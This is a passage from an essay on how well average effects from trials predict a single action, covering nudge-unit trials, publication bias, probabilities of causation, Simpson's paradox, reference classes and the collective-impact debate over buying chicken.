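Sometimes a programme does good that was not its main purpose. New York City runs a summer jobs scheme for young people. According to the review *Impact of summer programmes on the outcomes of disadvantaged or ‘at risk’ young people*, Gelber and colleagues found that mortality was 18% lower among participants than in the control group four years afterwards.

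Other programmes have had no detectable effect on what they were meant to change. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Policies and Interventions* combines three trials of programmes that prepare young people leaving foster or residential care to live independently. The effect on delinquency was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.11. If the trials are reliable, this interval rules out a large effect in either direction, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

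A programme can also change something its designers expected to lead to the outcome without changing the outcome itself. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* covers courses that try to reduce reoffending by improving young offenders' moral judgement. Participants' moral judgement improved by a small to medium amount, but there was no significant effect on reoffending. An organiser who tested only moral judgement would have reported a success. This mistake is tempting when the outcome is slow or hard to measure, because people usually measure something quicker and easier instead.

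### Nudges in journals and in government

Examples can't settle whether well-meant efforts help on average, because the answer depends largely on which examples are chosen. Better evidence would be the results of every trial in a field, including the disappointing ones. Something close to this exists for one kind of programme.

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a clearer letter, that leaves people as free to choose as before. Several governments have set up units to design and test nudges. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including all the trials run by two of the largest units in the United States. They compared these with nudge trials published in academic journals, taken from two earlier reviews. They measured take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged.

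In the trials published in journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4% above what it would have been without them. In the government units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%. DellaVigna and Linos used a statistical model to explain the difference. They attributed about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

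Selective publication, or publication bias, can exaggerate an effect because studies with striking results are more likely to appear in print. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points, from 17.5% to 18.9%, and many researchers each test it on 320 people, with a control group of the same size. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is about 3 points. To count as statistically significant, a rise has to be nearly twice that, about 5.9 points. Only about 7% of the trials will find a rise that large, and the average rise in those trials will be about 7 points. If journals publish only those trials, readers will think the nudge is five times as effective as it is, even though every researcher reported honestly. With 32,000 people in each group, almost every trial would be significant and the average would be close to 1.4 points.

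In this case, publication bias greatly exaggerated the size of the effect but did not reverse its direction. The average effect in the government trials was far too large to be due to chance, and missing failures can't explain it because all of the units' trials were included. Nudges by these units therefore did work on average, changing the outcome for a little over one person in a hundred.

Nudge units also come close to meeting the conditions under which aiming at an outcome works. A unit can send a letter, see within weeks who responds, compare the responses with those of a control group, and change the next letter. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos compared the units' results with predictions and found that most forecasters had overestimated the effects, while people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated. This fits the idea that feedback teaches people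 how much their methods achieve, though the practitioners may just have known the results of earlier trials. Nobody had similar experience with the Liberian men, because no large study had previously measured therapy's effects on crime over ten years, and the experts' predictions in that case were far too pessimistic.

### Counting successes and failures

The best count in this literature of how often tested programmes succeed comes from international development. The economist Eva Vivalt founded AidGrade to collect the results of evaluations. According to *Generalisability*, her data set came to include 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations? (link)* quotes an early version of her analysis. For the average combination of programme and outcome, such as cash grants and school attendance, 37% of studies found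 a significant benefit, 58% found nothing significant, and 5% found significant harm. When one study found a significant benefit, the next still had a 61% chance of finding nothing significant.

A trial can miss a real effect, and occasionally it finds one that isn't there, so we can't conclude from these results that 37% of programmes help, 58% do nothing and 5% do harm. By the usual standard of significance, a programme with no effect will seem beneficial in 2.5% of trials and harmful in another 2.5%. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 programmes, with one trial per programme.

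| | Trials detect half of real effects | Trials detect four fifths of real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmes that help | 73 | 45 |
| Programmes with no effect | 18 | 50 |
| Programmes that harm | 9 | 5 |
| Trials that find significant benefit | 37 | 37 |
| Trials that find nothing significant | 58 | 58 |
| Trials that find significant harm | 5 | 5 |

Both sets produce Vivalt's figures, although nearly three quarters of the programmes work in one and fewer than half in the other. The count therefore doesn't show what proportion of programmes work unless we know how sensitive the trials were. But helpful programmes outnumber harmful ones by at least eight to one in both sets, so the count supports the claim about the average unless the harmful programmes do much more harm than the helpful ones do good.

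Publication bias weakens this support. If every significant benefit was published but only half of the other results were, correcting for the bias would lower the share of significant benefits from 37% to 23% and raise the share of significant harms from 5% to 6%. Benefits would still be almost four times as common as harms. For the two to be equally common, there would have to be more than six unpublished harmful results for every published one. That seems unlikely, partly because a well-documented harm is striking enough to publish.

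Results also vary between studies of the same type of programme. A common way to describe this is to write the result of study i as

result of study i = μ + u(i) + e(i)

where μ is the average effect of that type of programme, u(i) is how far the true effect in that study differs from the average, and e(i) is chance error. Larger samples shrink e(i), but they do nothing to u(i), which reflects differences in the place, the participants or the people in charge. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found a large amount of this second kind of variation. Some of it was predictable. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even with sample size taken into account. This matters because a successful trial by a small, committed team is often the argument for a government to adopt the programme.

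A commenter in the discussion *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?* points out that how much of the variation remains unexplained depends on the model, so a better model might explain more. The commenter also worries that people often reason from a particular study they have in mind instead of using a model.

### Which programmes get tested

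Even a complete set of trials would cover only the programmes somebody decided to test, which are not a random sample of well-meant efforts. An organisation that agrees to a trial probably has more confidence in its work than one that refuses, and researchers tend to study ideas they find promising. Both make the tested programmes look better than the rest. But nobody runs a trial of whether food helps starving people, so trials also leave out some of the most effective things people do.

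Trials also tend to measure short-term effects on participants. If researchers had stopped following Cabot's boys in 1956, his programme would have looked like another with no clear effect. Trials can easily miss effects on other people too. If a course helps its graduates find jobs, some of those jobs may be ones that other applicants would have got, and a trial that just compares graduates with a control group would show only the benefit.

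Trials need many separate cases and an observable outcome in each. Under these conditions, people can learn from their failures, and even without a formal trial they have some chance of noticing that a method doesn't work. The measured averages therefore come from fields where trying is unusually likely to help. They support the claim that nudges help on average, and probably the same claim for development programmes, although many effects are too small to detect. They are a poor guide to efforts whose results nobody can compare with anything, including most work to reduce existential risk.

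Cabot and the organisers of the prison visits had a plausible account of how their programmes would work, and reasoning alone would not have shown that the programmes did harm. Researchers could discover this only by comparing participants with a control group, and in Cabot's case only after 30 years.

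## What an average effect says about a single action

A careful trial can show that a certain kind of programme works on average. But someone deciding whether to run it again needs to know what it will do this time, which the trial did not measure. Whether they can infer this from the average effect depends on what else they know about the action they are considering.

### The effect on one case

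Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the usual definition of an effect, which he takes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a single case u, such as a patient, a pupil or a border dispute. Write Y1(u) for what happens in that case with the action and Y0(u) for what happens without it. Then

effect on u = Y1(u) − Y0(u)

Here "without the action" means under the chosen baseline, such as the usual treatment.

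Only one of the two actions is ever taken, so nobody can observe the difference between their outcomes. In *Problem of causal inference*, Van Buuren imagines a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one after a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live for four years and never learn that the operation would have shortened her life by three years.

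Nobody can observe the same case both with and without an action, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In daily life, people deal with this by assuming that cases are alike. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, they credit the switch because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a moment before. Holland points out that they would be less sure if the light had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason. The assumption is harder to make about a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course, because the same child can't repeat that year with the old course. It is similarly hard to make about a border dispute.

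The definition also assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened. Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the usual way of ranking two actions by their consequences makes no sense on one reading and relies on a startling assumption of this kind on another. If a coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. When outcomes are chancy, we can define the effect on one case as the difference between two chances, p1(u) − p0(u). Definite outcomes are easier, so we begin with them.

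### Shares helped and harmed

Holland's "statistical solution" to the problem is to give up on the single case and estimate the average effect over a population. This works because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

average of (Y1 − Y0) = average of Y1 − average of Y0

A randomised trial estimates the two averages on the right from different people.

If the outcome is simply good or bad, every case belongs to one of four types. The action helps if the outcome is good with it and bad without it, and harms if the outcome is bad with it and good without it. In the remaining cases the outcome is good either way or bad either way, and the action makes no difference. Counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0, the effect is +1 in each case helped, −1 in each case harmed and 0 in all the others. So

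average effect = share helped − share harmed

Suppose a large randomised trial finds good outcomes in 60% of treated cases and 50% of untreated ones. The average effect is 10 percentage points, so the share helped is 10 points larger than the share harmed. The share harmed can't be negative, so the treatment helps at least 10% of cases. It also can't help more than 50%, because everyone it helps would have had a bad outcome without it, and only 50% would have had one. Both extremes fit the trial perfectly:

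| | Least harm | Most harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helped | 10% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 40% |
| Good either way | 50% | 10% |
| Bad either way | 40% | 0% |
| Good outcomes with treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Good outcomes without treatment | 50% | 50% |

*Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives general limits on the share of people a treatment helps. If p1 is the probability of a good outcome with the treatment and p0 the probability without it, that share is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. These limits can't be narrowed without further information. A bigger trial would not narrow them, since it would only measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely.

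The same arithmetic applies to past successes. Suppose an organiser credits the programme with one participant's success. Of all treated participants, 60% did well, and between 10% and 50% did well because of the programme. So the probability that the programme caused this particular success is between one in six and five in six.

If we assume that the treatment never harms anyone, the share of people it helps equals the average effect, 10%. That assumption is reasonable for a reminder to attend an appointment, but it would be a bad one for prison visits for teenagers or cuts in nuclear stockpiles.

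Researchers can sometimes detect the harm by combining a trial with data on people who choose whether to have the treatment. Suppose a trial's results are consistent with the treatment harming no one, and show that 60% of people would do well if everyone had it. In the population the trial drew from, where people choose for themselves, 70% do well. So at least 10% of people do well now but would do badly if everyone had the treatment. Nothing would change for those who already choose it, so these must be people who go without it and whom it would harm.

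Researchers can also narrow the limits by using characteristics they have measured, as Kuroki and Cai (2012) show in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the people in the trial are young and half are old. Among the young, 90% do well with the treatment and 40% without it, while among the old the figures are 30% and 60%. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%. But applying the limits to each group separately and then averaging shows that the treatment helps between 25% and 45% of people and harms between 15% and 35%, most or all of them old.

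### When most actions do harm and the average is still good

These limits apply when an action settles the outcome one way or the other. The specific claim is about probability, and when outcomes depend partly on chance, more possibilities fit the same results. The trial results would have been the same 60% and 50% if the treatment raised everyone's chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%. They would also have been the same if the treatment rescued slightly more than 10% of people from an otherwise certain bad outcome and very slightly lowered the chances of everyone else, who make up nearly nine people in ten.

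Efforts to reduce a risk could easily produce a few large successes and many small failures. Suppose 100 actions are all intended to lower some risk. Ten of them lower it by 1 unit each, and the other 90 raise it by 0.05 units each. Together they lower the risk by 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 units, an average of 0.055 units per action, even though nine out of ten actions make things worse. If the signs were reversed, the average effect would be harmful even though nine out of ten actions would help.

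The average is also hard to learn from experience when a few cases account for all the benefit. Someone who examined 20 of these actions, picked at random, would have about a one in ten chance of seeing none of the ten successes and concluding that such actions always backfire.

### Simpson's paradox

An average can mislead in another way when it comes from simply comparing people who did something with people who did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a population in which country people smoke much more than city people, and in which city pollution is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. With invented figures for 1,000 people in the country and 1,000 in the city, the result might look like this:

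| | Smokers | Lung cancer among smokers | Non-smokers | Lung cancer among non-smokers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 800 | 8% | 200 | 2% |
| City | 200 | 25% | 800 | 18% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 11.4% | 1,000 | 14.8% |

Smoking raises the risk of cancer in both the country and the city, but smokers as a whole have less cancer than non-smokers because most smokers breathe cleaner air. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The fires and the college admissions described earlier are other examples.

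Smoking adds 6 percentage points to the risk in the country and 7 in the city, so it adds 6.5 on average over the whole population. An action that raises a probability in every subgroup must also raise it on average over the same people. Smoking appears to lower the risk only in the confounded comparison of 11.4% with 14.8%.

Real comparisons of this kind can be mistaken for advice. Cartwright (1979) discusses a claim by TIAA, an American insurer for teachers and academics, that its policyholders live longer. They did live longer on average than customers of commercial insurance companies, but buying a TIAA policy is not an effective strategy for living longer. Someone who buys one joins a group with a high average lifespan without acquiring whatever makes its members live longer.

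### Must a cause work in every context?

Cartwright's remedy was to say that C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in every background context, meaning every combination of the other causes of E. One such combination is living in the country and not working with asbestos. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity. The contexts leave out any causes of E that C itself brings about. For example, smoking puts tar in the lungs, and tar causes cancer, so comparing only people with equal amounts of tar would hide the effect researchers were looking for. Brian Skyrms suggested a slightly weaker version, in which C has to raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none.

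On the unanimity view, a kind of action causes an outcome only if it never makes that outcome less likely, whatever the context. Anyone who knew that the action was a cause could then infer that it wouldn't make the outcome less likely in their own case. But perhaps hardly anything we call a cause meets this requirement. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, supposes that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average but lowers it for a small minority of people because of their constitution. On this view, smoking would then not cause lung cancer. And since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe that it does.

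Ellery Eells, who defended unanimity, replied that a causal claim is always about a particular population. In a population that includes the lucky minority, smoking is a "mixed" cause, neither positive nor negative. It is a positive cause among the rest and a negative one within the minority. This is more informative than a single verdict, but Dupré objects that people could then almost never say which population their causal claims were about. With 33 relevant factors, each present or absent, there are over 8.5 billion possible contexts, more than the number of people alive. Many would contain nobody, and many others only one person.

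Dupré's own proposal is that C causes E if C raises the probability of E in a fair sample, meaning one with the same mixture of contexts as the whole population. Writing B for a context, this requires that

the sum over B of P(B) × [P(E given C and B) − P(E given B without C)] > 0

A randomised trial estimates an average effect, and Dupré counts this in favour of his view. He says that if unanimity were right, we would learn almost nothing about causes from even the best trial, because it measures only the average.

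Dupré's proposal has an odd consequence, which Eells raised as an objection. Suppose smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points for people who exercise and raises it by 3 points for everyone else. If a fraction q of the population exercises, the average effect is 3(1 − q) − 2q = 3 − 5q points. On his proposal, smoking therefore causes heart attacks when fewer than 60% of people exercise and prevents them when more than 60% do, even though its effect on each person, given whether they exercise, stays the same. Dupré accepts this and doesn't see why anyone should find it surprising.

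*Probabilistic Causation* treats the dispute as one about how best to use the word "cause", since the two sides agree about which factors matter and where. That seems right. Eells himself used the quantity in Dupré's formula, calling it the "Average Degree of Causal Significance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* points out. But the choice of word affects what people infer. Hitchcock, in *Causal Generalizations and Good Advice* (2001), asks how many people could be protected by smoking before "smoking causes lung cancer" stopped being an accurate description of the population. Someone who takes the sentence to mean that smoking raises the risk for everyone will apply it too confidently to the next person they meet. In the heart attack example, the average would mislead a person who exercises whenever fewer than 60% of other people exercised.

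### The case for relying on the average

If someone knows only that an action belongs to a certain class, the effect they should expect from it is the class average. Suppose somebody must carry out one of the 100 risk-reducing actions without knowing which. Each is equally likely to be theirs, so the expected effect is the sum of all the effects, each multiplied by 1/100, which is the average.

This holds even though the action will probably do harm. Anyone who refused to act for that reason would also have to refuse a bet with a 90% chance of losing 5p and a 10% chance of winning £1. The bet is worth 5.5p on average, and by the same calculation the action is worth 0.055 units. Doctors are in this position whenever they prescribe a medicine that passed its trials to a patient about whom they know nothing unusual. The medicine may not help this patient, and may even harm them, but the doctor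 is right to prescribe it.

An action picked blindly from the 100 has a 90% probability of raising the chance of disaster. But on the evidence of the person who picks it, disaster is less likely if they act than if they don't. Both claims can be true because they use "probability" in different senses. People have to decide on the evidence they have, so if they know nothing more, the specific claim follows from the average claim in the sense that matters for their decision.

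Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, builds on this kind of reasoning to answer James Lenman. Lenman argued that if the right action is the one with the best consequences, we can have little idea what to do, because we don't know most of the consequences of anything we do. Burch-Brown thinks this is too pessimistic, on statistical grounds. She argues that we can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and so to adopt strategies based on them, even if we can't trace the consequences of any one action.

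Many actions of the same kind can be very likely to do good overall even when each one is almost as likely to do harm as good. Suppose, using invented figures, that each action has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit, plus unforeseeable effects that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 units. A single action then has a 50.4% probability of doing more good than harm. Over many actions, the foreseeable benefits grow in proportion to the number of actions, while the random effects, if independent, partly cancel, so the typical size of their total grows only with the square root of that number. The probability that the combined effect is positive is therefore 84% for 10,000 actions and 99.9% for 100,000.

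The unforeseeable effects cancel out only if they are largely independent of each other. The effects of a thousand grants that all spread the same mistaken theory of deterrence would not cancel out. If part of the effect is the same for every action, and that part has a standard deviation of 10 units, the probability that the total is positive stays below 54%, however many actions there are. Burch-Brown says that the law of large numbers applies only where it is appropriate to treat events as following some underlying probability distribution, and that it is difficult to specify when small influences cancel out.

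She also gives good intentions no special weight in her argument. A strategy, in her sense, is a way of going about things, and it need not aim at good consequences. Being affectionate to a friend out of love, for example, is a strategy that may do a great deal of good without aiming at the general good.

### When the average is the wrong expectation

People rarely know only that an action belongs to a class. The average for a class K is the right expectation for a particular action when

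expected effect given everything one knows = average effect in K

The average effect of a class of actions is the expected effect of a single action in that class if nothing you know about the action, including how you came to consider it, gives you reason to expect its effect to differ from the average. This fails if the action was not effectively a random draw from the class, if you know something else relevant about it, or if it also belongs to classes with different averages.

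The average effect of a set of projects can mislead a donor whose options are not a random draw from that set. Suppose there are 100 possible projects, of which 80 each do 1 unit of good and 20 each do 2 units of harm, so the average is +0.4. Other funders, who are fairly good judges, have already funded 70 of the good projects and 5 of the harmful ones. The 25 that still need money include 10 good and 15 harmful ones, so their average is (10 − 30)/25 = −0.8. A donor who relied on the average for all 100 would expect to do good but would probably do harm. The average effect of existing efforts can differ from the marginal effect of one more for other reasons too.

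Further knowledge matters in the same way. In the trial with young and old participants, the treatment produced an average gain of 10 points, but the old participants lost 30. A doctor who knows that a patient is old should therefore expect a loss. Knowing how an action works also matters. Someone who knows that a proposed cut in weapons would leave one side unable to retaliate can't rely on the average effect of past arms control. Donors nearly always know something of this kind, since they have at least read the application.

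People can easily use this as an excuse to ignore bad averages, because every project has some feature that makes it seem special. That feature is a reason to set the average aside only if it is associated with a different effect. An applicant's enthusiasm usually isn't, as Cabot's well-motivated counsellors showed.

The hardest failure is what philosophers call the reference class problem. An action belongs to many classes, and nothing about the action determines which one to use. Even two positive averages may be a poor guide to an action that belongs to both classes. Suppose 50 attempts at mediation were secret and 50 involved a neighbouring state, and that 10 of them were both. The 40 that were only secret did 2 units of good each, as did the 40 that only involved a neighbour, but the 10 that were both did 3 units of harm each. Then secret mediation has an average effect of (80 − 30)/50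 = +1, and so does mediation with a neighbour. Someone planning secret talks with a neighbour's help might be encouraged by both averages, even though past attempts that combined the two had an average effect of −3.

In an ideal reference class, no further fact about a case would change the probability of the outcome. Philosophers call such a class objectively homogeneous. Twardy and Korb distinguish this from contextual unanimity, which requires an action's effect to have the same direction in every context but allows it to be much larger in some contexts than in others. Hitchcock's second essay titled *Causal Generalizations and Good Advice* (2003) treats the choice of a reference class and the meaning of generalisations such as "smoking causes lung cancer" as converging problems.

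Courts face this problem when someone claims that an exposure made them ill. Tian and Pearl discuss Freedman and Stark's suggestion that the right probability is the one for people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. If every characteristic counted, the plaintiff would be the only member of the group, and the probability that the exposure was responsible would be either 0 or 1, with no way to find out which. Tian and Pearl believe that the law requires matching people only on the most specific characteristics for which reliable data are available.

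This is sensible advice, but reliability comes in degrees. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of a trial's result is about 0.7 points if it has 10,000 people in each group, 7 points if it has 100, and 14 points if it has 25. Narrower classes are more relevant and also noisier. A common compromise is to take a weighted average of the two results:

estimate = w × result in the narrow class + (1 − w) × result in the broad class, where w = d² / (d² + s²)

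Here s is the standard error in the narrow class, and d is how far the true effects in narrow classes typically lie from the broad average. Suppose the broad average is a well-measured +10 points, d is 7 points, and a trial in the narrow class gives −10. With 25 people in each group, the trial's weight w is 0.2 and the best estimate is +6. With 100 in each group the best estimate is 0, and with 400 it is −6. The broad average therefore counts most when there is little specific evidence, and counts less as that evidence grows. The value of d usually comes from how much effects have varied across similar classes, and nobody has this figure for efforts to prevent events that have never happened.

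### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

People deciding what to do in one place often have evidence only from another. Dupré stresses that a controlled experiment gives reliable evidence only about the population sampled. If smoking helped people who exercise and harmed everyone else, a perfect trial in a town where most people exercise would give the wrong answer for a town where few do. Vivalt found that results vary a good deal between studies of the same type of programme, which suggests that the problem is common.

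Nancy Cartwright returned to this question much later in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), written with Jeremy Hardie. They argue that a trial shows that a policy worked where it was tested. To predict that it will work somewhere else, they say, one must also know that it can play the same causal role there and that its "support factors", the other conditions it needs in order to work, are present. For example, a smaller class needs a good teacher and a room to meet in.

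One of their examples is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved much less. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the men did the shopping and a mother-in-law controlled the food, so teaching the mother didn't change what the child ate. Planners could have learned this by asking who bought the food in Bangladesh, but not by repeating the Indian trial with ten times as many families.

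### Why a shared aim makes a poor reference class

The donor who reasons that trying to prevent war makes war less likely is grouping actions by their aim. But an action's effect depends on how it works and on the circumstances, and actions with the same aim may differ in both. Prison visits for American teenagers and therapy for Liberian men both aimed to reduce crime, but we can learn almost nothing about the therapy from the results of the visits.

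The average for such a class also depends on which methods are popular. In 1800, attempts to cure a fever often involved bleeding, and today they include antibiotics. The aim is the same, but the average result is much better. A physician in 1800 who somehow learned the modern average would have been wrong to take it as a reason to expect bleeding to work.

Actions with the same aim can even be opposites, like the proposals for a smaller and a larger role for low-yield American nuclear weapons. If one of these lowered the risk of war and the other raised it by the same amount, their average effect would be zero, which would not be the effect of either.

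An aim is still some evidence about the outcome in fields where people can see when their methods fail and drop them. But those fields usually have a record of how the particular method has performed, which is a better guide than the aim. A town that wants fewer missed hospital appointments can look up how well reminder letters have worked, and doesn't need to know how well attempts to improve attendance work in general.

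## When one person adds to the efforts of many

Identical contributions to a shared effort can have different effects, because what each one achieves depends on how many others there are. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. The group has saved five lives per rescuer, but the fifth rescuer saved nobody by joining and would have done better to save one person somewhere else. Kagan (2011) uses this example, modelled on some by Derek Parfit, in *Do I Make a Difference?* to show that a person's share of what a group achieves isn't the same as the difference that person makes.

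Write F(n) for the difference that n contributions make compared with none. Then

average effect of n contributions = F(n) / n

marginal effect of one more = F(n + 1) − F(n)

For the rescuers, F(4) and F(5) are both 25, so the average effect of five rescuers is 5 lives and the marginal effect of the fifth is zero. A donor to a large cause needs to know the marginal effect, but the available figure is usually the average.

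Philosophers have mostly discussed this gap as a problem about what individuals ought to do. If everyone stopped buying factory-farmed chicken, billions of birds a year would be spared a miserable life, but a farm seems unlikely to raise fewer birds because one customer bought something else. Many call this the inefficacy problem, and Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls it the problem of collective impact. The same doubt arises about voting and driving less. Chicken is a good first example because economists have measured how production responds to demand, while nobody can measure how humanity's chance of survival responds to people's efforts.

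### One chance in 25

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan give much the same answer to the doubt. In Kagan's version, a butcher buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of making the purchase that triggers an order. The expected effect of buying a chicken is

(1/25) × 25 + (24/25) × 0 = 1 chicken

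By the same calculation, a customer who abstains has a 1 in 25 chance of sparing 25 chickens, and so spares one in expectation. This is also the average effect, since the shop orders one chicken for every chicken it sells. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, a customer who abstains has a 1 in T chance of sparing T chickens.

In Norcross's larger example, the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each of them ate 25 chickens a year. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year. The expected number spared is 25 a year, the same number that person used to eat.

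Kagan adds a correction. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the person who made the 50th purchase changed nothing, because the next customer would have made it instead. But if exactly 50 people buy one, every one of them makes a difference, since 49 sales would have led to only one crate. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of this at 1 in 25, so the result is the same as before.

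He also allows an exception when someone reliably tells a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, because the customer then knows that a 67th purchase will harm no chickens.

People who find the calculation suspicious may be treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all, a mistake that Chappell (2021) calls rounding to zero in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*. Chappell also considers it a fallacy to say that a system responds to large changes but never to small ones, since enough small changes make a large one.

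### Budolfson's objection

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, objects that the exception is the usual case. He sets out the reasoning of Singer, Norcross and Kagan roughly like this:

1. You know that some number of people, within a range of n, will do A, and that n people doing A would have effect E.
2. You don't know how many people will do A.
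3. So the expected effect of your doing A is E/n.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can be unsure how many people will act and still know that the number will almost certainly be far from any threshold. Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would therefore make him print 5,000 more T-shirts only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one that month. For the expected effect to be one T-shirt, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000, and anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that it is far smaller.

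A second version of the argument repairs the logic:

1. The average effect of the n people who do A is E/n.
2. You have no further evidence about the effect of your doing A.
3. So the expected effect of your doing A is E/n.

Budolfson accepts that something like this may be reasonable for a person who knows only the average. But he thinks the second premise is nearly always false, because we know something about how supply chains work.

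Budolfson's evidence concerns both the chance of an effect and its size. There is waste at every stage of the supply chain for meat. For example, a wholesaler can sell leftover meat for dog food and needn't order less. Budolfson calls this slack a buffer, and says that buffers matter even if they are small, provided they are reliably present. One customer's choice would have to get past every buffer to affect a farm, so the chance that it does is close to zero. Even if a purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds. They tend to raise as many animals as their land and budgets allow, and they often respond to bad conditions by feeding them less. Any effect would therefore be too small to make up for how unlikely it is.

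He concludes that the expected effect of one purchase is closer to zero than to the average effect, and that there is no general proof that the expected and average effects are equal.

Michaelson gives a milder example in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*. A butcher orders 25 more chickens if he sells 23 in a day, and the number that other customers buy follows the total of two twelve-sided dice. One more purchase triggers the order only if the others buy exactly 22, which has a probability of 3/144, or 1 in 48. The expected effect is therefore 25/48, or slightly more than half a chicken, although Michaelson says that the expected harm is far less than that of killing one chicken. Uneven sales can also push the expected effect above one chicken. If the butcher ordered at the 14th sale instead, one more purchase would trigger the order when the others bought 13, the most likely total,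 and the expected effect would be 25/12, or about two chickens.

### How much does a buyer know?

Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, agrees that there is no general proof, but thinks that Budolfson draws the wrong conclusion from buffers. Buffers move thresholds, usually further apart, rather than removing them, and a threshold that people rarely cross tends to have a larger effect when they do. To show that a purchase makes no expected difference, we would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson tells us both in Richard's case, but Hedden thinks that even industry experts don't know them for chickens, especially over the long run. A fall in profits that changes nothing this year may still lead someone to leave the industry later.

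The T-shirts illustrate the disagreement. If the buyer's beliefs about how many others will buy follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, the expected effect of one purchase depends on the curve's width.

| Standard deviation | Chance that exactly 18,000 others buy | Expected extra T-shirts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 in 80 billion | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.3 |

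The first row fits Richard's record best. But the threshold is the same in all three rows, and someone less sure that next month will resemble the past should expect a much larger effect.

Hedden points out that voters, unlike people buying chicken, can learn from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold. If one candidate has a large lead, a voter can be confident that one more vote won't matter. In a close race, one vote is still unlikely to change the result, but so much may depend on the result that the vote is worth casting.

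In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022, later published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell also give up the claim that the expected effect must equal the average. They start instead from data about large changes. On one estimate, American farms raise about 76 more chickens for every 100 more that people buy. The figure is below 100 because extra demand raises the price, so other people buy less. A million extra purchases, scattered across the country over a week, should therefore lead to about 760,000 more chickens.

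They have two arguments for applying this to a single purchase. The first is about parity. If d(k) is the expected effect of the kth extra purchase, then

d(1) + d(2) + ... + d(1,000,000) = 760,000

so the average of these effects is 0.76. The first purchase could have a much smaller effect only if some later ones had a larger effect. But a million purchases across the country come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if the first extra purchase in a shop did almost nothing and the third did a great deal, or if the effect of a purchase in one town depended heavily on sales in another.

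The second argument doesn't need this assumption. Even if production rises in large, irregular jumps, a customer doesn't know where the jumps are in relation to total sales. Suppose the customer expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The probability that the total falls within any particular range of a million is then at most 0.04. If a million extra purchases never add more than two million chickens, the expected effect of a single purchase is at least

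0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens

Isaacs and colleagues warn against taking this number literally, but they think it shows that the effect isn't hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the average.

They also answer the point about long supply chains. If each shop sent changes in its orders by carrier pigeon, only one pigeon in ten arrived, and the wholesaler's messages to the farm got through equally rarely, the expected effect of one purchase would be divided by 100, but so would the effect of a million purchases. Since large changes in demand do affect production, single signals can't get lost nearly as often as Budolfson supposes. Waste doesn't by itself remove a purchase's expected effect either. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell wastes a lot of meat, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales.

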